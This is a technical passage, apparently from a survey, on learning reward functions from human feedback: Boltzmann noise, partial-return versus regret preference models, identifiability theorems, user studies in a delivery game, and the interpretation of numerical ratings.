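This tolerance requires a single β for the whole task, but people may concentrate harder on some decisions than on others. A log ratio of 5 means a shortfall of 10 where β is 0.5 and 100 where β is 0.05. If β varies between states by unknown amounts, the learner can compare shortfalls within a state but not across states. With only two actions in each state, no comparison within a state is possible either, and the choices reveal no more than optimality labels do.

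### Two possible answers, graded errors

The extra information comes from the way mistakes depend on the shortfall, and it is available even if the person can only answer "optimal" or "not optimal". Suppose the person calls an action optimal with probability σ(α + βA\*(s,a)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability and α sets how often the person recognises an action that really is optimal. With α = 2 and β = 0.5, the share of "optimal" labels for each action approaches these values:

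| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under R₁ | 88% | 82% | 5% |
| Under R₂ | 88% | 8% | 5% |

The learner recovers the shortfalls by converting each share p into log odds, log(p/(1−p)), which equal α + βA\*. The action with the highest share in a state is optimal, so its advantage is zero and its log odds are α. Subtracting α from the log odds of the other actions gives βA\*. Under R₁, the log odds of a and b are 2 and 1.5, so βA\* for b is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. Dividing by β = 0.5 gives b an advantage of −1.

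The same calculation partly checks the model. If α is the same everywhere, the highest share of "optimal" labels must be the same in every state. If that share is 88% in one state and 70% in another, at least one assumption is false. But the check can't confirm that the response curve is logistic, and a different curve would convert the same shares into different shortfalls.

Noise that doesn't depend on the shortfall doesn't reveal its size, even when the noise affects choices instead of labels. Suppose a person takes the best action 70% of the time and otherwise picks one of the three actions at random. The frequencies are then 80%, 10% and 10% under both R₁ and R₂. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that such a policy shows which action has the highest expected value but not how far the others fall below it. A learner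 that wrongly assumed Boltzmann choice with β = 0.5 would calculate a shortfall of about 4.2 for both b and c under either reward.

An algorithm can also fail to use graded errors in the labels. *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trains an agent by treating a "good" label as a sign that the action's advantage is zero and a "bad" label as a sign that it is negative, without specifying how negative. This rule suits error-free labels, but it doesn't use how often an imperfect action is labeled "good" to estimate how negative that action's advantage is.

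### Irrational behaviour as evidence

If mistakes can carry information, a perfectly rational person may be a poor source of data. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) test this idea in *Human irrationality*. They worked with simulated people, because the true reward of a real person is unknown and experimenters can't choose how a real person is irrational. Each simulated person calculated values by the usual recursive equation with one part altered:

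| Irrationality | What changes |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | A weighted average that favours better actions replaces the maximum over actions |
| Illusion of control | The person exaggerates or understates how predictable outcomes are |
| Optimism or pessimism | Good outcomes, or bad ones, seem likelier than they are |
| Prospect bias | Gains and losses count on a logarithmic scale, with a separate weight for losses |
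| Extremal | The best moment matters more than the total |
| Myopic discounting | The discount factor γ is too low |
| Myopic planning | The person looks only a fixed number of steps ahead |
| Hyperbolic discounting | The person discounts the near future steeply and the far future gently |

Their Boltzmann chooser differs slightly from the one above because noise also enters the estimates of future value. The two are the same for single decisions.

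The first experiment used 20 random tasks with ten states and two actions. Three states carried rewards, each with four possible values, giving 64 possible reward functions. A learner that knew the exact kind and degree of the person's irrationality watched up to 30 steps of behaviour at a time and updated its probabilities by Bayes' rule. The score was the log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the learner gave to the true reward. With enough data, every irrationality except prospect bias had at least one setting that produced better inferences than perfect rationality. Optimism did best, followed by treating all possible outcomes as nearly equally likely, and then by Boltzmann noise with β = 10. Many other settings made inference worse, especially the most extreme ones.

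Results were similar on a five-by-five grid of ice, holes and two rewards, which also shows why irrationality can help reveal a reward function. A rational person detours around a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether the nearer reward is worth 1 or 0. A person who plans only five steps ahead goes to the nearer reward when it is worth 1 but not when it is worth 0, so only the short-sighted person's path reveals which of the two values it has.

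In the third environment, a driver merged into a lane between two slower cars. The four possible rewards differed in how much the driver cared about speed, and the irrationality was a short planning horizon. Guessing among four equally likely rewards gives a log loss of about 1.39. The learner scored 1.38 after watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead, so it had learned almost nothing. It scored 0.82 when the horizon was five steps and 0.69 when it was three. The drivers with shorter horizons went off the road to overtake when they cared enough about speed, while the driver with the longest horizon merged much the same way under all four rewards. This experiment supports the general claim about irrationality, but it tested short-sightedness, not noise that depends on the shortfall.

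The stronger evidence for Boltzmann noise is a proof. Chan and colleagues measure how informative a person is by the mutual information between the reward and the person's policy, which is how much knowing the full policy would reduce uncertainty about the reward. In an example with one state and two actions, the first action gives a reward of θ, which is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to N, and the second gives 0. A rational person always takes the first action, so the policy carries no information about θ. A Boltzmann chooser takes it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βθ)), which is different for every θ, so the policy determines θ and carries log N of information. The gap between the two is therefore log N, which grows without limit as N increases.

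The paper also gives a case where the extra information is useful. In the original task, a rational person again behaves identically for every θ. The paper then constructs N new versions of the task with different transition probabilities, so that the best action in version i depends on whether θ is at least i. Acting optimally in all of them requires the exact value of θ, which only the Boltzmann chooser's behaviour reveals.

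A person can also be more informative than a rational person without acting any less predictably. In another example, the rational policy is again the same for every reward, but a contrived person uses a different deterministic policy for each one, so the policy identifies the reward. However, a deterministic policy can carry at most n log k of information, while the probabilities of a Boltzmann chooser have no such limit.

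The proof about Boltzmann choice assumes that β is known. If β could be any positive number, the observed frequency would fit every value of θ from 1 to N, each with its own β, and the Boltzmann chooser's choices would reveal only that θ is positive.

In the experiments, when the learner assumed Boltzmann noise with β = 10 but the simulated person had some other irrationality, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored the data and kept its initial probabilities. In the grid, for example, a short-sighted person goes to the nearer reward because the better one lies beyond the planning horizon. A learner that assumes Boltzmann noise infers that the nearer reward must be almost as good. The harm from assuming the wrong model was much larger than the differences between kinds of irrationality under the right one. But a learner that assumed the right kind of irrationality with the wrong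 degree still often did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise, and so did a learner that confused the two kinds of myopia.

### The cost of measuring large shortfalls

Knowing a policy exactly requires unlimited data, and this matters most when mistakes are rare. If a person chooses between two actions and β times the shortfall is 10, the probability of the worse action is 1/(1 + e¹⁰), or about one in 22,000. If the product is 11, the probability is about one in 60,000. A learner that watches a thousand choices will very likely see no mistakes in either case, so it can't reliably tell the two apart.

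Write x for β times the shortfall. With N choices between two actions, the squared standard error of the estimate of x is about (2 + eˣ + e⁻ˣ)/N. The table shows how many choices are needed for a standard error of 5% of x:

| β × shortfall | How often the worse action appears | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 2.1 | 160,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 3.7 | 2,000 |
| 2.4 | 1 in 12 | 900 |
| 5 | 1 in 149 | 2,400 |
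| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 88,000 |

The last figure is rough because it corresponds to only about four mistakes. It takes many choices to learn from people who choose almost at random, because the two frequencies are nearly equal, and from people who are almost perfect, because they hardly ever err. The number needed is smallest between these extremes, at a product of about 2.4. A single β can't give every action that product. With β = 0.5 under R₁, the product is 0.5 for b and 5 for c.

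If the person never takes an action, the learner can put only a lower limit on its shortfall. If c doesn't appear in 1,000 choices between a and c, the learner can conclude with 95% confidence that β times c's shortfall is more than about 5.8. A million choices without c would raise the limit to about 12.7. With β = 1, the learner still couldn't tell a shortfall of 20 from one of 2,000. For the most harmful actions, a realistic set of choices is therefore not much more informative than labels.

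The same exponential appears in guarantees for learning from comparisons. In *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) measure difficulty by κ, the largest value of 2 + eˣ + e⁻ˣ when x is the difference between the total rewards of two episodes. (Their printed formula has twice the maximum total reward in the exponents, but their definition gives the maximum itself.) The number of comparisons in their guarantee grows with κ². They also study a person who compares single actions by optimal advantage. The exponential then depends on the largest shortfall of a single action instead of the largest total reward. In a long task with a maximum total reward of 50, where no single mistake loses more than 2, the exponential term in κ is e² instead of e⁵⁰.

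Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, show that a learner that only needs a good policy can avoid needing exponentially many comparisons as the range of rewards grows. In their setting, people compare pairs of language model responses and choose between them according to a Boltzmann model. If the rival response is poor, a good response and an excellent one both win nearly every time, so the learner needs an enormous number of comparisons to tell them apart. Their algorithm works in stages and draws the rival responses from the policy learned in the previous stage. The rivals therefore improve with the policy, which keeps the comparisons close enough to be informative. The algorithm never has to measure how bad the poor responses are, and the number of comparisons in its guarantee grows polynomially with the range of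 rewards.

Someone who does need the size of a large shortfall can sometimes measure smaller ones and add them, because log ratios add. If β times the gap between two options is 10, comparing them directly takes about 88,000 choices. Comparing each with a third option halfway between them takes about 2,400 in total for the same precision. The saving is smaller when the third option lies close to one of the others. In the running example with β = 1, b lies within 1 of a under R₁ and within 1 of c under R₂, so going through b still leaves a gap of 9 to measure, and the total falls only to about 34,000 choices.

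## Comparing two stretches of behaviour: by reward collected or by decision quality

Many systems learn from comparisons in which a person watches two short clips of an agent, such as two three-step drives through a town, and picks the better one. Researchers call each clip a segment, a run of consecutive states and actions. This choice is harder to interpret than a choice between actions, because the person may be judging the reward the agent collected during the clip or the quality of its decisions.

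Most methods assume that people judge the gain. They use the partial return G(X), which is the discounted sum of the rewards collected within segment X. With Boltzmann noise, the probability of preferring X to Y is

**P(X over Y) = σ(β(G(X) − G(Y))),**

where σ is again the logistic function. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge the decisions instead. Their model compares the regret of the two segments, which is the discounted sum of the shortfalls of the actions in each:

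**P(X over Y) = σ(β(regret(Y) − regret(X))), where regret(X) = −Σ γᵗA\*(sₜ,aₜ).**

Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, and there is no discounting. In one segment the agent takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away from it. Both segments collect −2, so a person who compares partial returns has no preference. But each step away has a shortfall of 2, because the agent has used one step and is now one step further from the goal. The regrets are 0 and 4, and with β = 1 a person who compares regret picks the segment towards the goal 98% of the time.

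When outcomes don't depend on chance, the shortfall of a step is V\*(s) − R(s,a,s′) − γV\*(s′). Adding up the shortfalls over n steps cancels the values of the states in between and leaves

**regret(X) = V\*(s₀) − G(X) − γⁿV\*(sₙ).**

Regret therefore includes the partial return, but it also depends on how good the situation was at the start and end. Knox and colleagues compare a car speeding towards a wall it has not yet hit with one that escapes a crash with a scrape. The car about to crash has the higher partial return, because its penalty comes after the clip ends.

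If both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task, the state values make no difference and the two models agree. In the running example, with β = 0.5, both models predict that the person prefers a to b 62% of the time under R₁ and 99% of the time under R₂.

The two models also predict different preferences when outcomes depend on chance. If a lottery ticket costs more than it pays on average, buying one has a positive shortfall even in a clip where the ticket wins. A person who compares clips by regret would usually prefer one in which nobody bought a ticket, while a person who compares them by partial return would usually prefer the clip with the winning ticket.

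### What comparisons by partial return reveal

Skalse and colleagues prove five theorems about feedback based on total reward. They distinguish fragments from complete trajectories. A fragment can start in any state and have any finite length, including zero. A complete trajectory begins in one of the task's starting states and continues forever, with zero reward once the task has ended. The learner has unlimited data and knows β, γ and the transition probabilities.

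| Theorem | What the learner observes | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7 | The exact total reward of every complete trajectory | Shaping with Φ = 0 in all starting states; rewards of unreachable steps |
| 3.8 | Boltzmann comparisons of all fragments | Only the rewards of steps that can't happen |
| 3.9 | Boltzmann comparisons of all complete trajectories | Shaping with the same Φ in all starting states; rewards of unreachable steps |
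| 3.10 | Error-free comparisons of all fragments | Rewards of steps that can't happen, and at least the scale of the rest; at most, any change that keeps single-step rewards in order and zero at zero |
| 3.11 | Error-free comparisons of all complete trajectories | At least the scale and everything that Theorem 3.9 leaves open |

Exact totals don't reveal shaping if Φ is zero in the starting states. In the earlier two-decision task, suppose taking the prize gives 10 and everything else gives 0. Setting Φ to 10 in the second state changes the rewards to 9 for waiting, 0 for taking and −10 for refusing. Waiting and then taking the prize still has a discounted total of 9, and the other two trajectories still total 0. Comparisons of complete trajectories reveal only the differences between totals, so they also don't reveal a constant added to every total.

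Comparing fragments removes this ambiguity. In the proof of Theorem 3.8, the person compares a single step with an empty fragment, whose total is zero, so the step's reward equals the log odds of preferring it, divided by β. With β = 0.1, the person prefers taking the prize to nothing 73% of the time if its reward is 10, but only 50% of the time if its reward is 0. Repeating this for every step recovers all the rewards that can occur, including how an action's reward varies with the next state. Feedback that depends only on A\* cannot reveal this much. However, the result requires people to say whether a step is better than nothing happening, which may be a strange question in many tasks.

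Error-free comparisons don't show how large a difference in reward is. Someone who never makes mistakes prefers b to nothing under both R₁, where b is worth 9, and R₂, where it is worth 1. With Boltzmann noise and β = 0.5, the person prefers b 99% of the time under R₁ and 62% of the time under R₂. Skalse and colleagues caution that learning the size of rewards from these frequencies relies on unlimited data and on the exact form of the noise. Knox and colleagues call reliance on such noise "an undesirable crutch", since the noise is supposed to represent human error.

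Error-free comparisons can still reveal the relative sizes of rewards if the segments are long enough. Skalse and colleagues show this with a task that has one state and two actions, worth 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice is worth as much as taking the second once. The person's indifference between these two segments fixes the ratio of the rewards, leaving only their scale unknown.

The running example is the opposite case, because the task ends after one decision. The fragments reveal only that a is better than b, b is better than c, and c is worth nothing, which is true under both R₁ and R₂. If the person faced the same decision twice, an error-free comparison could distinguish the two rewards. With γ = 0.9, choosing b twice is worth 17.1 under R₁ and 1.9 under R₂, while choosing a and then c is worth 10 under both.

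### Recovering the optimal policies

Knox and colleagues ask whether comparisons reveal enough for a learner to act well. They consider unlimited comparisons between all pairs of segments of some fixed length, without assuming that the learner knows the discount γ. They call a preference model identifiable if any reward and discount that fit the comparisons have the same set of optimal policies as the true ones.

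By their Theorem 3.1, the regret model always passes this test. The result doesn't require Boltzmann noise, only that the person prefers the lower-regret segment more than half the time and is evenly split when the regrets are equal. The comparisons then rank all the segments by regret. A segment has zero regret if all its actions are optimal and positive regret otherwise, so the optimal segments tie for the top of the ranking. Every optimal action appears in at least one of them and no other action does, so the top of the ranking shows which actions are optimal in each state.

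Partial return can fail this test, and Theorem 3.2 uses a simple gamble to prove it for error-free comparisons. An agent can play safe and get 0, or gamble with equal chances of winning and of losing 10. If a win is worth 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and the agent should take it. If a win is worth 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 on average and the agent should play safe.

| | Win of 11 | Win of 9 |
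|---|---|---|
| Optimal action | Take the risk | Play safe |
| Order by partial return | Win, safe, loss | Win, safe, loss |
| Regret of playing safe | 0.5 | 0 |
| Regret of the risk, whether it wins or loses | 0 | 0.5 |

A person who compares partial returns without error gives the same answers in both cases, and longer segments don't help because nothing happens after the gamble. Comparing whole gambles instead of their outcomes would avoid the problem. A person who compares regret does reveal which action is optimal, but some people would find the answers odd. When the win is worth 11, this person has no preference between a clip that gains 11 and one that loses 10, and prefers both to playing safe. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how the interface presents the question.

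Graded noise also solves this problem for partial return. With β = 0.1, the person prefers a win of 11 to the safe outcome 75.0% of the time and a win of 9 to the safe outcome 71.1% of the time. In both cases, they prefer the safe outcome to the loss 73.1% of the time. The gamble is worth taking if they prefer the win to the safe outcome more often than they prefer the safe outcome to the loss, so the learner doesn't need to know β. But the learner needs about 4,000 answers to each question before the gap between 75.0% and 73.1% is twice its standard error.

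Partial return can also fail when nothing depends on chance. Suppose an agent can leave a room through a one-step shortcut with a reward of −3 or by a two-step detour. Under one reward function, each step of the detour gives −1, so the detour is better. Under another, each step gives −2, so the shortcut is better. If segments have one step, error-free comparisons are the same under both reward functions, because each step of the detour has a higher reward than the shortcut. Comparing the whole detour with the shortcut would distinguish the two reward functions, but those segments have different lengths. Knox and colleagues show how to construct a similar task for any fixed segment length by making the detour one step too long to fit in a segment.

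### Constant shifts and unknown discounts

Two other failures of partial return remain even with Boltzmann noise. One occurs in tasks that can end after different numbers of steps. Suppose again that each step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches a goal, and now add 2 to every step's reward. Comparisons between segments of equal length stay the same, because both totals rise by the same amount. But the agent now receives 1 for every step, so it does best by never reaching the goal.

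With γ below 1, adding c to every reward is the same as potential shaping with Φ = −c/(1−γ) in every state, so it doesn't change which actions are optimal in a task that never ends. In a task that can end, Φ must be zero after the end, so the shift is not potential shaping and can change which actions are optimal.

The learner can detect the shift by comparing segments that end after different numbers of steps. One way is to pad the shorter segment with steps in the finished state, where the reward is fixed at zero. If one segment has three steps before the task ends and the other has one, a shift of 2 adds 6 to the first total and 2 to the second. Regret comparisons don't need this padding, because a shift that changes which actions are optimal also changes which segments have zero regret, and therefore the person's answers.

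Comparing one-step segments by partial return also fails to reveal the discount, because the partial return of a one-step segment is its reward, whatever the value of γ. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 and finish, or wait, with a reward of 0, and take a reward of 2 at the next step. With γ = 0.9, waiting is worth 1.8 and is optimal, but with γ = 0.4 it is worth 0.8 and finishing immediately is better. These comparisons can reveal all three rewards, but not whether the agent should wait.

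A person who compares regret prefers waiting if γ is 0.9 and taking the smaller reward if γ is 0.4. One-step comparisons by regret don't reveal γ either, since a reward equal to A\* has A\* as its optimal advantage under every discount. But the learner doesn't need to know γ to choose the best action, because the comparisons reveal that action directly.

### Why the two papers don't conflict

According to Skalse and colleagues, noisy comparisons by partial return can determine every reward that can occur. Knox and colleagues prove that comparisons by partial return may not even determine the optimal policies. Both results are correct, but they rest on different assumptions. Theorem 3.8 of Skalse and colleagues takes the discount γ as known and allows comparisons between fragments of different lengths, including empty ones, which rules out the constant shift. The failure in the gamble requires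 error-free comparisons, and Skalse and colleagues agree that error-free comparisons of fragments are insufficient for finding an optimal policy in some tasks.

The papers also use "identified" differently. Skalse and colleagues list every change to the reward that leaves the feedback the same, whereas Knox and colleagues require only that the learner recover the optimal policies. A complete table of error-free optimality labels already meets that requirement, so Theorem 3.1 guarantees only as much information as the labels provide, although regret comparisons can contain more. The next table shows how much more they contain when β and γ are known.

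| Comparisons | What partial return reveals | What regret reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free | The order of the totals, which may not show the optimal actions | The optimal actions and the order of the other actions' shortfalls |
| Boltzmann, one-step segments | Every reward that can occur, up to a constant added to all of them | Every shortfall |
| Boltzmann, segments of any length | Every reward that can occur | Every shortfall |

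As with Boltzmann choices among single actions, the learner finds each action's shortfall by comparing that action with an optimal one, and it can't detect reward shaping or redistribution from regret comparisons.

Which model is more informative therefore depends on the noise. With Boltzmann noise and segments of any length, partial return is strictly less ambiguous, because the learner can compute every shortfall from the rewards. Without noise, neither model is less ambiguous than the other, because regret distinguishes the two gambles and partial return can distinguish some rewards that differ only by shaping.

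### How people compared drives in a delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested which model describes people better by recruiting 143 people online to judge clips from a delivery game. In the game, a van moves on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 and hitting a sheep loses 50, and either event ends the game. Each step subtracts 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick road, while coins add 1 and roadblocks subtract 1. The participants learned these rewards as dollar amounts and played several practice rounds. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, and most clips were three steps long.

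The researchers removed 58 people who did poorly on a test of the rules and another 35 who had preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. This left 50 people and 1,812 comparisons. The researchers measured how well each model predicted the answers by its log loss on data that they had not used to set β:

| Model | Log loss |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |
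| Separate weights for start value, partial return and end value | 0.55 |

Regret predicted the answers better, but its loss of 0.57 means it typically gave the person's actual answer a probability of only about 56%, compared with about 54% for partial return. In the most flexible model, the value of the final state counted almost as much as the partial return, and the value of the starting state counted about half as much. Pure regret would give all three the same weight. Allowing for a fixed share of random answers did not improve any of the models.

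Regret also made it easier to learn a good reward from few comparisons. With sets of about 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial return model. With about 180 or more, both models always did so, but partial return reached this result only after a second round of data collection. The rewards it learned from the first round produced worse driving than random actions. To help this model, the researchers included pairs of segments that ended at different times in the second round, which can reveal a constant shift.

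The results support the regret model, but the study has two limits. Many of the pairs came from situations where the models disagree, so the difference in log loss may not be typical of ordinary clips. The game also had no chance events, so the study did not test whether people ignore luck, as the regret model predicts they do in the gamble.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

If people compare regret but a method assumes they compare partial return, the method learns A\* and treats it as a reward, because the two formulas are the same except that one has A\* where the other has R. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* finds that the consequences are milder than one might expect.

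If the learner recovers A\* exactly, the mistake doesn't change the optimal policies. The highest reward available in every state is zero, so the best possible total from every state is zero too. An action's immediate reward is therefore its full value, and the best actions stay the same. In terms of the earlier identity, the learner has set all the state values to zero and kept the shortfalls. This can speed up learning, because the agent sees immediately how much total reward a bad action loses. In simulations on 100 grid tasks, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned faster from advantages estimated this way than from the true reward.

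The trouble comes from the constant that comparisons between stretches of equal length can't determine. In the task where each step has a reward of −1, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2. If all the learned numbers are 1.5 too high, these become 1.5 and −0.5. A step away and back then adds up to 1, so an agent that treats the numbers as rewards keeps stepping back and forth and never reaches the goal. An agent that takes the action with the highest number in each state still goes straight there.

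The researchers compared these two ways of using the learned numbers in 1,080 simulated runs on small grids. The two methods performed differently in 75 runs. The researchers had predicted that the agent maximising total reward would avoid ending the task when some loop had a positive total, and would try to end it when every loop had a negative total. On this basis, they correctly predicted the better method in 73 of the 75 runs. In the other two, both methods were close to optimal.

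Adding zero-reward steps after the end of the task moved the highest learned number in each state closer to zero, but not all the way. The learner could instead subtract the highest number in each state from every number in that state. That correction is right if people compare regret, but it can change the optimal policies if they compare partial returns. The paper suggests that fine-tuning language models on comparisons of single answers may also learn advantages, which would be harmless in that case because the system favours the answer with the highest score.

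### Influencing how people answer

A researcher can try to make people's answers fit a chosen model instead of searching for the model that fits people best. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested three ways of doing this with the delivery game. All three are meant to leave what people want unchanged and alter only how they turn it into comparisons.

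In one experiment, the interface showed 39 people the partial return of each segment and 43 people the regret, while a control group of 42 saw no number. Nobody told the participants to use the numbers, but in both groups the answers fitted the displayed quantity significantly better than the control group's answers did. Rewards learned from these two groups' answers also led to near-optimal driving more often at almost every dataset size. This method can't be used in practice, because computing the numbers requires the reward that the comparisons are supposed to reveal.

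Changing only the question is much easier. Rewording it also moved answers towards the chosen model, but the effect was significant only for some models and settings.

In the training experiment, people learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised using it with feedback. Each group had ten people, who each compared 50 pairs. The trained groups' answers fitted the chosen model significantly better than those of an untrained group. But these groups also saw a different question, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of training. Training in regret led to better learned rewards, but training in partial return did not.

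A practical system would have to train people on one task and ask them about another whose reward is unknown. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people on the delivery game and then showed them a spaceship game with different rewards, training in partial return still affected their answers, but training in regret did not. People trained in regret also reported more difficulty concentrating and following the method, and the researchers suspect that fatigue explains the result. Calculating partial return only requires adding up the rewards in the clip, while calculating regret also requires working out the best result the agent could have achieved from the start of the clip and the best it could still achieve from the end.

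## Numerical ratings and unknown response scales

A score of 7 for an action is useful only if the learner knows which quantity the person is scoring and how the person converts that quantity into a number. With that knowledge, the score may directly provide information that the learner would otherwise have to infer from choice frequencies. People may judge clips by either the reward collected or the quality of the decisions, and the same uncertainty affects scores for single actions.

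### What a score measures

A score could be an action's immediate reward, its advantage over what the learner currently does, or its advantage over the optimal policy. If the learner's policy is π, V^π(s) is the value of state s under π, and Q^π(s,a) is the value of taking action a once in s and then following π. The advantage over the current policy is A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s). Unlike A\*, it is positive for any action that improves on the learner's behaviour.

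The earlier two-decision task shows the difference. Waiting leads to a prize worth 10, every other reward is 0, and γ is 0.9.

| What the person scores | Wait | Stop | Take | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Advantage over a learner that stops but would take the prize | 9 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Advantage over a learner that stops and would refuse the prize | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
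| Advantage over the optimal policy | 0 | −9 | 0 | −10 |

TAMER, a framework by Knox and Stone, treats each score as an example of the reward for the action just taken. It learns to predict these scores and picks the action with the highest predicted score. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) points out that this rule ignores later rewards, so it makes more sense if the scores are values of Q\*, which already include the consequences of an action. If people score immediate rewards, their scores give a TAMER learner no basis for preferring waiting to stopping.

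MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), assumes that people score A^π. To test whether scores depend on the learner's behaviour, the researchers asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. After every step, participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise). In the first two episodes, the dog crossed the forbidden cells ("bad"), took a safe detour ("alright") or took the shortest safe path ("good"). In the third episode, every dog took the detour.

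The first step of that episode was the same for everyone, but its average score was 9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. Scores after bad behaviour differed significantly from those in the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other.

This is good evidence that the baseline can move, but weaker evidence that people report A^π. A dog that repeats its usual detour has zero advantage over its own policy, yet participants gave it −18.3. If participants always compared the dog with the optimal policy, that would explain the negative scores in the alright and good groups, but not the positive scores after bad behaviour.

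### Exact scores relative to a known policy

Suppose the person does report A^π exactly and the learner knows π. Rearranging the definition of A^π gives the earlier identity with π in place of the optimal policy:

**R̄(s,a) = V^π(s) − γE[V^π(S′)] + A^π(s,a).**

The scores determine the last term but don't constrain the state values. Any numbers V(s) can replace V^π(s), as long as they are zero in states where the task has ended, and the resulting reward produces the same scores. The argument is the same as for A\*, except that it uses the average over the learner's actions instead of the maximum. It works because the scores average to zero in each state. The reward can otherwise vary only by redistribution among next states.

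The scores therefore contain the same information about the reward as the shortfalls. To convert scores into shortfalls, the learner can treat the scores as a reward and calculate the optimal advantages. This works because A^π is the expected reward after potential shaping with Φ = V^π. In a task with one decision, this only requires subtracting the highest score from each score. Under R₁, the scores for a, b and c are 10, 9 and 0 if the learner always takes c, and 1, 0 and −9 if it always takes b. In both cases, subtracting the highest score gives 0, −1 and −10.

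In longer tasks the learner has to plan. In the third row of the table, waiting and stopping both score 0 because the learner would refuse the prize. By planning with these scores, the learner finds that waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 more than stopping. A learner that just took the action with the highest score would miss this until it had started taking the prize and the person had scored waiting again.

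### When the learner misreads the baseline

The conversion fails if the baseline changes during training and the learner ignores the change. Suppose a learner under R₁ always takes c at first, so the person gives b a score of 9. Later the learner always takes a, and a receives 0. If it stores both scores as fixed rewards, it values b 9 points above a, although b is worse by 1. MacGlashan and colleagues report that TAMER could unlearn good behaviour in their robot experiments because trainers praise an action less once the robot has learned it.

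Recording the learner's policy when each score was given prevents the mistake. The 9 then means that b is worth 9 more than c. The 0 for a contains no information about its reward, because an action the learner always takes has zero advantage over the learner's policy, however good or bad the action is.

Treating scores as rewards can also make an agent step back and forth forever, as it did with learned advantages that were too high. A trainer can cause this by praising steps towards the goal without penalising steps away. Exact advantages over a single fixed policy do not cause it by themselves. Without discounting or chance, the state values cancel around a loop, so the scores add up to the loop's true reward.

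A learner that only needs a good policy can tolerate some uncertainty about which quantity people are rating. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) proves that the E-COACH algorithm converges whether people score immediate reward, advantage over the current policy, or agreement with a target policy (1 for the target action and 0 for any other). The proof guarantees convergence to a local optimum or a saddle point, which may not be the best policy. After each score, the algorithm adjusts the probabilities of all the actions taken so far in the episode, so earlier actions get credit for later rewards. When the scores are advantages, the later ones average to zero, so including them adds noise but no bias.

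The original COACH does not discount later scores in this way. Given immediate rewards, it behaves as if γ were 1. In the earlier choice between a reward of 1 now and 2 at the next step, it would learn to wait even when γ is 0.4, which makes the later reward worth only 0.8.

If a learner converges to a good policy, we still know little about which rewards the scores can distinguish. Scores that are 1 for agreeing with a target policy and 0 otherwise are the same under R₁ and R₂, but the other two kinds of score show how much worse b is than a.

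### Scales with a few levels

People rarely report exact quantities. On a scale with a few levels, they choose the level whose range contains the quantity. Suppose a person calls an action "good" if its shortfall is below 2, "acceptable" between 2 and 6, and "dangerous" above 6. If the learner knows these cut-offs, it can infer from each rating which range the shortfall is in. Action b is good under R₁ and dangerous under R₂, so its rating distinguishes the two rewards. But shortfalls of 1 and 1.9 receive the same rating, and c's rating of "dangerous" sets no upper limit on its shortfall.

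If the learner doesn't know the cut-offs, ratings of good, good and dangerous for a, b and c also fit R₂, with cut-offs at 9.3 and 9.6. In general, applying the same increasing function to the shortfalls and the cut-offs leaves every rating unchanged. Error-free ratings with unknown cut-offs therefore reveal only the order of actions that receive different ratings.

Graded errors can make up for unknown cut-offs. The earlier logistic labels were two-level ratings with a cut-off at a shortfall of 4, and the learner could recover the shortfalls from the log odds without knowing that cut-off. However, the learner must know the shape of the noise to use this method.

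Averaging level numbers adds a different assumption, that the levels are equally spaced. Suppose a person rates a, b and c as 3, 2 and 1. A policy that always takes b has an average rating of 2, and so does one that takes a half the time and c half the time. The first policy's average reward is 9 under R₁ and 1 under R₂, while the second's is 5 under both. The ratings determine which of two policies is better for every possible spacing only if one policy has at least as large a share of outcomes at or above every level as the other.

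Bond and Lang (2019) make this objection to research on happiness in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*. Surveys often ask whether people are "very", "pretty" or "not too" happy, and researchers use the answers to compare the average happiness of groups. Bond and Lang show that, without strong assumptions about the scale, the answers do not determine which group has the higher average. In nine prominent areas of happiness research, they could reverse standard results with plausible transformations of the scale.

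*Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by making the average score the objective. A person gives each whole episode a score from 0 to K − 1, and the probability of each score is a softmax function of the episode's features, with separate weights for each score. The algorithm estimates these weights and favours policies that might have a high average score given the remaining uncertainty. This answers Bond and Lang's objection only if the designer wants the highest average score. The method would rank an equal chance of scores 0 and 3 above a guaranteed score of 1, even if an outcome scored 0 were a disaster.

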